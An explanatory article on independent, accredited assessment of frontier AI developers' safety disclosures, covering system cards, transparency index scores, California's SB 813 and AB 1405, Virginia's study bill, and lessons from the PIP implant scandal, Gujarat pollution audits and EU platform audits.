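# Accredited third-party assessment of frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

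## What frontier AI developers disclose and what outsiders cannot check

In third-party assessment of artificial intelligence, an organisation separate from both the AI company and its regulator examines the company's systems or its statements about them. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Frontier developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, largely out of public sight, and then publish an account of the tests. Regulators, customers and journalists read this account without seeing the underlying evidence.

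### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers write system cards (some call them "model cards") and normally publish them with new models. The online essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces the form to a short document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for reporting a model's intended use, its evaluation data and the ethical questions around it. Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what nine model providers publish. A typical card gives scores for general ability, then for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and then for safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests. Some cards add findings from outside testers.

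A safety framework applies across a developer's models. It states which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, and it gave no company more than a C+ (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). So a claim that a model "stays below our threshold" means little unless readers know which version of the framework set that threshold.

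In a risk report, the developer uses its tests and safeguards together to argue how much danger its models pose and why it finds that level acceptable. The report may cover several models and appear between releases. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic promises in its April 2026 policy to publish risk reports with few redactions and to provide a private version for outside reviewers. California and the European Union now legally require some disclosure about frontier risks, but developers still write the disclosures themselves.

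### Four kinds of claim

These documents contain statements that need quite different evidence. For example, an invented company's card for its model, Larch, might include all four sentences below.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | "Larch refused 97% of 1,500 requests for help in making a virus more contagious." | The requests, the scoring rule and the exact version of Larch |
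| Description of method | "Testers reworded each request ten ways and counted it as refused only if all ten attempts failed." | The test code and the logs of each attempt |
| Statement about process | "The safety committee read the full results nine days before release." | Minutes, dated drafts, interviews with staff |
| Judgement | "The risk that Larch will help someone to start an epidemic is low." | All the evidence the company had, its definition of "low", and a reason to accept that definition |

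The 97% figure can be accurate and the judgement still wrong, because the other 3% might include the only requests that matter, or because a determined attacker would try a hundred rewordings instead of ten. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly distinguish descriptive claims (the model achieved a certain score) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). They count a claim as normative when its author uses it to argue that a model should be released, that it falls above or below a danger threshold, or that a safeguard is adequate.

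The paper describes an "evidential inversion", in which readers get less evidence to check a claim as the claim becomes more important. Researchers who report an ordinary image-recognition score usually publish the code, the model weights and the test set. Safety scores tend to come as a summary figure. For a finding that outside experts got no significant help towards a weapon, readers typically get a few paragraphs of prose and no protocol, and for a card's overall conclusion they get almost no traceable method. The paper bases this ranking on its own reading of two transparency indexes, not on a count of cards, so the ranking is better evidence that disclosure falls as claims become more important than of how much it falls.

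Their remedy is reproducibility, which helps outsiders check test results and methods but is much less useful for checking statements about process. Rerunning an experiment cannot show whether a committee read the results nine days before release or only received them.

### What the public product leaves out

A skilled outsider with a paid account who wanted to confirm the 97% would first have trouble establishing which version of Larch the company tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, points out that a developer may keep a dangerous system for internal use or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Testing the public product reveals nothing about those other versions. The public version also changes. *Silent Updates* records that DeepSeek's label "deepseek-chat" led to a succession of different systems over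 nineteen months. Google's cloud service offers a model name that always points to the latest stable release. *Silent Updates* objects that nothing ties a published result to the model a customer reaches today.

Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to assess a model's abilities. Developers often test those abilities with the model's filters off and its tendency to refuse removed, since either would mask what it can do. Outsiders test the model with all its safeguards on. When Larch gives a useless answer about viruses, the cause may be ignorance, a trained refusal or a separate filter, and these have different implications if someone later finds a way around the filter. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit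 notice to users. An outsider's measurement of that performance would reflect the safeguard as well as the model's underlying ability.

Outsiders also cannot see the 1,500 requests. Developers have a decent reason to withhold them, since a list of effective test requests about weapons would help people who want weapons. Brundage and colleagues accept this reason for withholding details of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But without the requests, outsiders cannot judge whether they were hard or whether they had appeared in the model's training data.

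Records of public tests usually omit settings that anyone would need to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers results from public leaderboards, open test software and community contributions, found that 95.6% of records lacked the limit on the length of the model's answers, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For tests of models acting as agents, every record lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation.

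Unreported runs are even harder to check, because readers see no sign of them. Suppose Larch's true ability is above the company's danger threshold, but by luck it has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one run. Over five independent runs, the chance of at least one score below the threshold is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A card that reports only that score contains no false number, but it lacks completeness, the assurance that no relevant result, run or incident has been left out. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that published material in general seldom reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding.

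Private deliberations are the hardest thing for outsiders to check. The same paper describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An outsider with an account can see the launch but not that pressure. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessment, so they have an interest in concluding that outsiders need access. The point about what outsiders can learn from a product still holds.

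Outside testing still has some value, because independent testers do cover safety benchmarks with public questions. *Evaluation Cards* found that the developer was the only source for just 0.8% of the records on these benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. But a collection of public records cannot include the confidential tests a company uses to make a decision about biological weapons risk.

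Even cooperative disclosure can leave outsiders unable to check a developer's safety claims. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and an updated risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research centre CETaS each evaluated the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure regime now observable. But key sections of the risk report remained redacted, the capability tests relied heavily on internal methods, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

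### How much developers disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover how the model is built (data, computing power, labour), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers wrote reports for the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average as a result.

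The average score was 41 out of 100. The table shows the scores of IBM, which ranked first, and five companies nearer the frontier. It also shows the share of the five risk indicators and the five mitigation indicators that each company met.

| Company (model scored) | Overall, out of 100 | Risk indicators | Mitigation indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 95 | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 46 | 60% | 80% |
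| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 41 | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 35 | 60% | 80% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 31 | 20% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 32% | 37% |

The overall score is a poor guide to safety disclosure specifically. OpenAI discloses far more about risk than Google but ranks below it because the index also covers training data, energy and customers. IBM scored 95, but it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, which is well below frontier scale. Its score does show that near-complete disclosure is possible for a company that wants it.

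Four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that would let someone else repeat a risk evaluation. No company published what others would need to repeat tests of its safeguards, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk.

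The fall in the average from 58 in 2024, which news coverage has dwelt on, needs careful interpretation because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. According to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that submit their own reports tend to score higher, so some of the drop reflects companies being less willing to cooperate with the index. But some companies have also stopped publishing facts that they used to publish, so part of the drop is a real decline in transparency.

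The index also describes models that were current in May 2025. *Silent Updates* found that, by August 2026, seven of nine providers published numerical safety results and six compared each version with earlier ones. The amount of disclosure has therefore probably grown since the index, at least among large providers, but it has not always become more detailed. Simula notes that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left out some details about contaminated training data that the company had previously disclosed.

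### Late and missing cards

Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, despite promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit the following year. When Google did publish a card, Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called it "meager" in a later Fortune article and complained that it lacked the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous answers. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before release, or might have finished them and held the results until the model reached all its users. He could not tell from outside whether the omission reflected a serious failure of safety practice or a publishing policy.

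xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) observes.

A more recent case raises the question of what counts as a separate model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a card only for Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophe, including biological research, and traces the same gap in OpenAI's Pro models back to o3-pro. The title goes further than the evidence, because the post reports only that there was no known safety evaluation of Pro, not that none took place. Without a card,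 outsiders cannot tell whether Pro was evaluated.

### Disclosure, verification and usability

Complaints about transparency conflate disclosure, verification and usability. Disclosure means that the developer has published the information. Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, means confirming that a specific claim is true. Usability means that the person who has to make a decision can use the information. The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company could in principle score 100 by publishing false statements.

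A disclosure can also be verified without being comparable to another company's. An auditor might confirm Larch's 97% figure in full, but a hospital choosing between Larch and a rival still could not compare their results if the rival had used different questions and a different definition of refusal. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that sections, metrics and risk categories differ so much between companies that buyers find comparison extremely difficult. Two hundred pages written in a company's own terms are also likely to be hard for readers to use.

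Brundage and colleagues think developers could not close the gap simply by publishing more, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose releasing test materials publicly where that is safe and having them reviewed confidentially where it is not. Where even confidential review is impossible, authors would have to make a weaker claim than "below threshold", since nobody else could examine their evidence. This rule would apply only to papers at one conference, however, and developers publish system cards on their own websites. Both proposals require someone outside the company to examine material that the public will not see.

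Other industries have met this problem, and three mechanisms recur:

- Delegated assessment is an arrangement in which the law leaves the examination of a company to a private assessor and the regulator relies on the result. Large online platforms in the EU must hire independent auditors every year, and European vehicle authorities lean on outside technical services to test new models of car.
- Data access is a right or permission for outsiders to examine a company's internal records, data or systems. EU law lets approved researchers request data from large platforms, while crash investigators can read the recorder inside a car.
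- Proxy evaluation means measuring something that outsiders can observe in place of the quantity of interest, which they cannot. Researchers run dummy accounts to estimate what a platform recommends to real users, and regulators long tested car exhaust on laboratory rollers as a stand-in for pollution on the road.

In practice they overlap. An auditor legally appointed to assess Larch would still need access to the logs, and might well run its own proxy test.

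## How assessors are accredited, chosen and paid

If an auditor confirms that Larch refused 97% of dangerous requests, readers have to trust the auditor, who might not know how to test a model or might want the company's business again next year. Industries that rely on outside assessors usually handle this with a chain of checks. An organisation writes a standard for assessors, and an accreditation body tests each assessor against it. The assessor then examines the company. Someone supervises the assessor and can withdraw its accreditation if the work is bad.

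### What an accreditation body tests

Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, publish the main standards for assessors in a series numbered from 17000. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms and ties accreditation to specific activities, so accreditation always has a scope. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water is not thereby accredited to measure lead in paint.

ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies. An assessor applies for accreditation for a particular scope. The accreditation body reads the assessor's procedures and past files, questions its staff and normally sends someone to watch a real assessment. It returns at intervals to check that the assessor still meets the standards. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, while several private ones operate in the United States. Accreditation bodies also review one another under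 international agreements, so that a certificate from one country can be accepted in another.

For an assessor of Larch, competence would include having graders who know enough virology to recognise a dangerous answer among Larch's answers about viruses. Impartiality is mostly about money and past relationships. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example, a certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying that system. The accreditation body also checks whether the assessor follows the same documented method each time, and whether its records would let another team see how it reached its conclusion.

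Three standards in or near this family bear on AI developers:

- ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI risk. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and adds requirements about auditors' knowledge of AI. These bodies certify companies against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that carry out tests.
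- ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that check whether a claim is true or, for a claim about the future, whether it is plausible.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these written for AI, but its scope is limited. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited certifier. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI risk. It doesn't confirm any score in a system card, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could follow its procedures and still release a model that helps people make weapons, if those procedures allowed it.

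The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, would suit the 97% figure better, and the standard for checking claims would suit a whole system card, but both are general. ISO/IEC 17025 covers both blood tests and concrete samples, and the laboratory must supply a validated test method. An accreditation body could examine a laboratory's staff and records thoroughly and still have no agreed test for whether a model gives real help to someone making a virus.

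### Accreditation, designation, registration and licensing

News reports and even legislators use these words loosely, although they offer the public quite different protection.

| Status | How an assessor gets it | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | It passes an accreditation body's tests against a published standard | It was competent and impartial for a stated kind of work when last tested |
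| Designation | A public authority chooses it for a role that a law describes | It met that authority's criteria, which may be strict or loose |
| Registration | It gives its details to an official list | The authority knows who it is and where to send complaints |
| Licensing | A public authority gives it permission to do work that is otherwise illegal | It met the conditions for a licence and could lose it |

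A law can combine these forms of approval. An authority may accept accreditation as proof that an assessor deserves designation. A legislature can also turn a simple register into something close to a licence by banning anyone not on it from doing assessments, as California has now done.

### SB 813 and designated verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires AI companies in California to hire an auditor, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, calls them "new audit requirements". SB 813 expressly leaves companies free to develop and sell AI without an auditor, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary.

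SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the measures for that assessment. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It sets no deadline for designating any IVOs.

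The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risk, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, but it may not agree to payment that depends on the result. It also may not depend on those companies for its operations or management. Grounds for suspension include misleading statements in an application or audit report, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

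An applicant also has to propose the benchmarks and methods that it will use, so the organisation that carries out the assessment may also write much of the standard. This arrangement makes sense because specialists can revise a test faster than a state agency can. But a company that is free to choose its IVO could hire the one whose tests look easiest to pass. Whether that happens will depend on how demanding the agency's criteria are.

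Earlier versions of the bill would have given companies a much stronger reason to take part. In 2025 the bill had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. One version made certification an affirmative defence in lawsuits over harm from the model. The next replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, so a person hurt by a certified model would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite its certificate. The legislature removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A developer can show the audit to the court, and the injured person can argue that it was poor or looked at the wrong thing.

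I think legislators gave up some demand for assessors in exchange for public safety when they removed the legal shield. The shield would have attracted developers to the scheme, but it would also have made a lenient IVO very valuable to them. Without it, developers have less to gain from a weak certificate, but also less reason to seek certification at all.

### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

The second law applies to many more assessors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law.

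California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor who examined whether Larch's developer had working procedures for following its framework would therefore be conducting a covered AI audit. A laboratory that measured how well Larch can break into computer networks, for the developer's own information, probably would not. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined the term by whether the AI system itself met minimum safety and reliability requirements. Under both final laws, the auditor instead examines the company's controls.

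To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services and a written operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. AB 1405 requires neither an examination nor accreditation, so people who use the registry will have to judge an auditor's quality for themselves. The agency must also state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

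The rules on independence have more force:

- An auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
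- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

The last rule is weaker than the one in an earlier version, which also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor could sign a favourable report on Larch and begin discussing a job with its developer a few days later. The general rule against impaired independence might prohibit an understanding they had reached before the report was signed, but someone would have to prove it existed.

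Every audit report must describe its limitations, including matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in access or evidence. This is probably the most useful provision for a reader of system cards, because an auditor who never saw the failed test runs would have to disclose that. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it. The auditor keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years.

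Licensed accountants get different treatment, often called an exemption, although they still have to register. The law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's own rules and the report covers the required subject matter. Those rules include the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about accountants.

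Accountants have long experience with independence rules, so a second set might add little. Their expertise in frontier AI is less obvious, although their professional code requires them to be competent for the work they accept. Their attestation standards permit several kinds of engagement. An "examination" is meant to provide high assurance, a "review" is meant to provide limited assurance, and "agreed-upon procedures" produce a list of findings with no overall conclusion. AB 1405 does not specify which of these a covered audit requires, so readers will need to check the accountant's signed report to see which kind was done.

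The law does not require routine inspections, and supervision depends heavily on complaints. Members of the public can report misconduct online, and the agency may then investigate and remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct. The agency estimated running costs of $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 version of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fifty auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small non-profit. The final programme may cost less, and the law caps fees at the reasonable cost of administration but does not require them to cover all of it.

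### Virginia studies a licence

Virginia considered a stricter approach. As introduced, HB 797 would have let organisations apply to a state technology agency for a licence to act as IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature reduced the bill to a feasibility study before passing it. The enacted text, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a joint legislative commission to examine the risks from AI, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards already apply and how much a verification scheme would cost. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a scheme. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) records that the commission's report was due by 1 November 2026 and that the legislature provided $25,000 for the work.

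Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that backed the California bills, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that Virginia's legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if HB 797 works as intended. In Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026), Cliff Hayes, the delegate who sponsored HB 797, promised AI regulation in the 2027 session and named chatbots, children's online safety and privacy as the likely subjects.

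Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model and sponsored SB 813, describes a system in which a state sets goals for outcomes and authorises competing IVOs to develop technical criteria and check products against them. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass receive a seal of approval and some evidence to use in court. Fathom compares this to financial auditing, product safety and clinical trials, but outside scrutiny is mandatory for companies listed on a stock exchange and companies developing new drugs.

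Two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) dates to 4 June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, review their results and revoke licences for misconduct. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

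### Whether there is anything to accredit against

Industry groups argue that this is premature. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. If two competent auditors could examine Larch and reach opposite conclusions because they used different tests, a customer would learn little from a certificate issued by either. The certificate might even do harm if customers took it as a reason to stop asking questions.

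The Chamber also doubted that a state could supply the missing standards. At the time, SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to write them, and the Chamber replied that seven people could not have the expertise for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The trade association TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes and that companies could face conflicting "best practices". These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but their description of the technical problem is largely accurate.

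Among supporters, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, agreed that reliable standards were missing and said this was the reason to create a body that could write and update them. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which standards were right, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime and learn from it. By June 2026 it wanted binding tests for frontier models, along with published standards for evaluators and possibly a licensing system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from the industry letter that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and by what standards.

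Much of the disagreement comes from using "standards" for both the auditor's conduct and the model's safety. Standards for conduct already exist, and an accreditation body can use them to check whether an assessor keeps proper records, employs qualified people and avoids auditing its own work. Most of those rules can be applied without any knowledge of viruses. There is no agreed way to decide how much help with a virus is too much, or how many rewordings of a request a test should include. The Transparency Coalition calls the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognised standard, which overlooks ISO/IEC 42001, but neither document covers those questions.

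The objection is therefore strong against certificates that declare a model safe, but much weaker against audits of narrower claims. An auditor doesn't need a national standard for biological risk to check that Larch's developer ran 1,500 requests and counted the refusals correctly. The enacted laws partly reflect the problem. The legislature dropped the commission from SB 813 and told the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois, which does require annual audits, also refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

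### A designated assessor and a hidden product

A complete chain can still fail, as it did with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required breast implant manufacturers to obtain approval from a "notified body", a private assessor designated by a national government. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which examined PIP's design file and certified its quality system. PIP sold implants around the world.

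PIP was filling many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it had not declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's account in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It announced every visit in advance. It did not have the implants tested or examine PIP's business records, which might have shown purchases of the wrong silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. A French court later sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

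The Court of Justice held that EU law had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Liability was a matter for national courts, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, but patients needed an assessor whose methods could detect a deceptive manufacturer. The EU later strengthened its supervision of notified bodies and now requires them to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years.

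An audit of an AI developer could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that Larch's developer gives an auditor a file on its testing procedures and arranges interviews three weeks ahead, while its engineers quietly use a different and more capable version of the model. An auditor who checks only the file may certify procedures that were never applied to the more capable version. AB 1405 would oblige the auditor to report material gaps in its access, but the auditor cannot report gaps it does not know about, and the bill would not give it a right to arrive unannounced or to choose which version to test.

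### What happens when the company pays

PIP selected and paid its assessor, though this doesn't prove that the payment caused the failure. Better evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission annual pollution audits and hired and paid the auditors themselves. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

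In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for two years, leaving the others with the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose them.
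- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

The researchers also took independent measurements at plants under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the exhaust). Auditors had reported only 7%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people doesn't alone explain the improvement.

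Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. In a bell-shaped distribution, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. This effect was modest compared with the effect on the auditors' honesty. The plants presumably cut emissions because they could see that the regulator would now receive more accurate reports.

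The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. Random assignment and repeat measurements may have mattered as much. It does show that auditors with the same training can behave very differently when their incentives change. SB 813's ban on payments that depend on results would leave assessors with most of the incentive that Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment, because a company could pay the agreed fee for an unwelcome report and hire someone else the next year.

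Each part of the remedy would work differently for AI than for factory exhaust. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second assessor could check the 97% only if the developer had kept the test materials and the exact version of Larch that was tested. No comparable measurement could check the judgement that the overall risk is "low". Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risk, and some of their staff used to work for the developers.

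### How AI assessors are funded now

Assessors of frontier models are currently funded in different ways. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, relies mainly on donations. It does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Irregular, a commercial security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. Firms that certify management systems generally charge the companies they certify, just as accounting firms charge the companies they audit.

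Each source of funding can put pressure on an assessor. A commercial assessor with only a handful of possible clients would lose much of its income if one left. Donations avoid that problem, but donors may hold shares in AI companies or have strong views about AI risk, and they can stop giving. Governments may want to attract AI companies or buy their products. Even an assessor that takes no money from developers usually depends on them for access, so a developer unhappy with a critical report could decline to cooperate on its next model.

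In its 2026 proposal, as the Assembly committee summarises it, Anthropic says evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and suggests paying them through government grants or pooled funding. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose who examines Larch, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. If Larch's developer could still pick its evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to please it even if the fund paid. The new state laws leave that choice with the developer. Illinois requires large frontier developers to retain their own auditors, and California lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses.

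## Independent audits of online platforms

The EU uses delegated assessment for large technology companies, and the results are public. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia. Article 37 requires each of them to have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets duties that range from publishing a contact address to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. The systemic risk duties most resemble an AI developer's safety framework, because the platform itself identifies its risks and decides how to address them.

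### What the law requires

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false reports. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets conditions on the auditor's expertise and independence but does not require accreditation or official designation. The auditor may not sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

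The European Commission, the EU's executive and the main supervisor of these platforms, set out the audit method in a supplementary law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", the high but not absolute confidence that American accountants aim for in an "examination".

Auditors also set a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change their conclusion. Suppose a platform must confirm receipt of each report of illegal content, and an auditor finds that 6 of 200 sampled reports, or 3%, have no confirmation. An auditor with a 5% threshold could pass the platform, while one with a 2% threshold could not.

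Under the regulation, auditors' tests may include measurements and experiments on algorithms. In practice, auditors choose between testing the company's controls and testing the outcome, which they call substantive testing. For example, the DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor could check that engineers review this feature before every update, or open an account, switch profiling off and see what appears.

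The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied but could improve, or that the auditor had remarks on the platform's own benchmarks. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the auditor must explain why in what is often called a disclaimer.

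A platform whose audit report is not fully positive has a month to adopt an implementation report, in which it accepts each recommendation or justifies refusing it. It must publish the audit within three months. The Commission can take the results into account, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, but it is not obliged to agree with them.

### X's first audit

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting as its auditor, a firm better known for investigations and litigation work than for auditing accounts. FTI's team included former regulators, a forensic accountant and a data scientist with machine learning experience. The team worked from 17 March to 26 August 2024, and its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), covers the year to 23 August.

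FTI did more than read documents when it audited X. X had said that only people in the EU could use its tool for reporting illegal content, but FTI tested the tool and found that it worked worldwide. This did not break any rule. FTI also reported that X appeared to treat accounts with many followers or a "verified" status differently when it enforced its rules.

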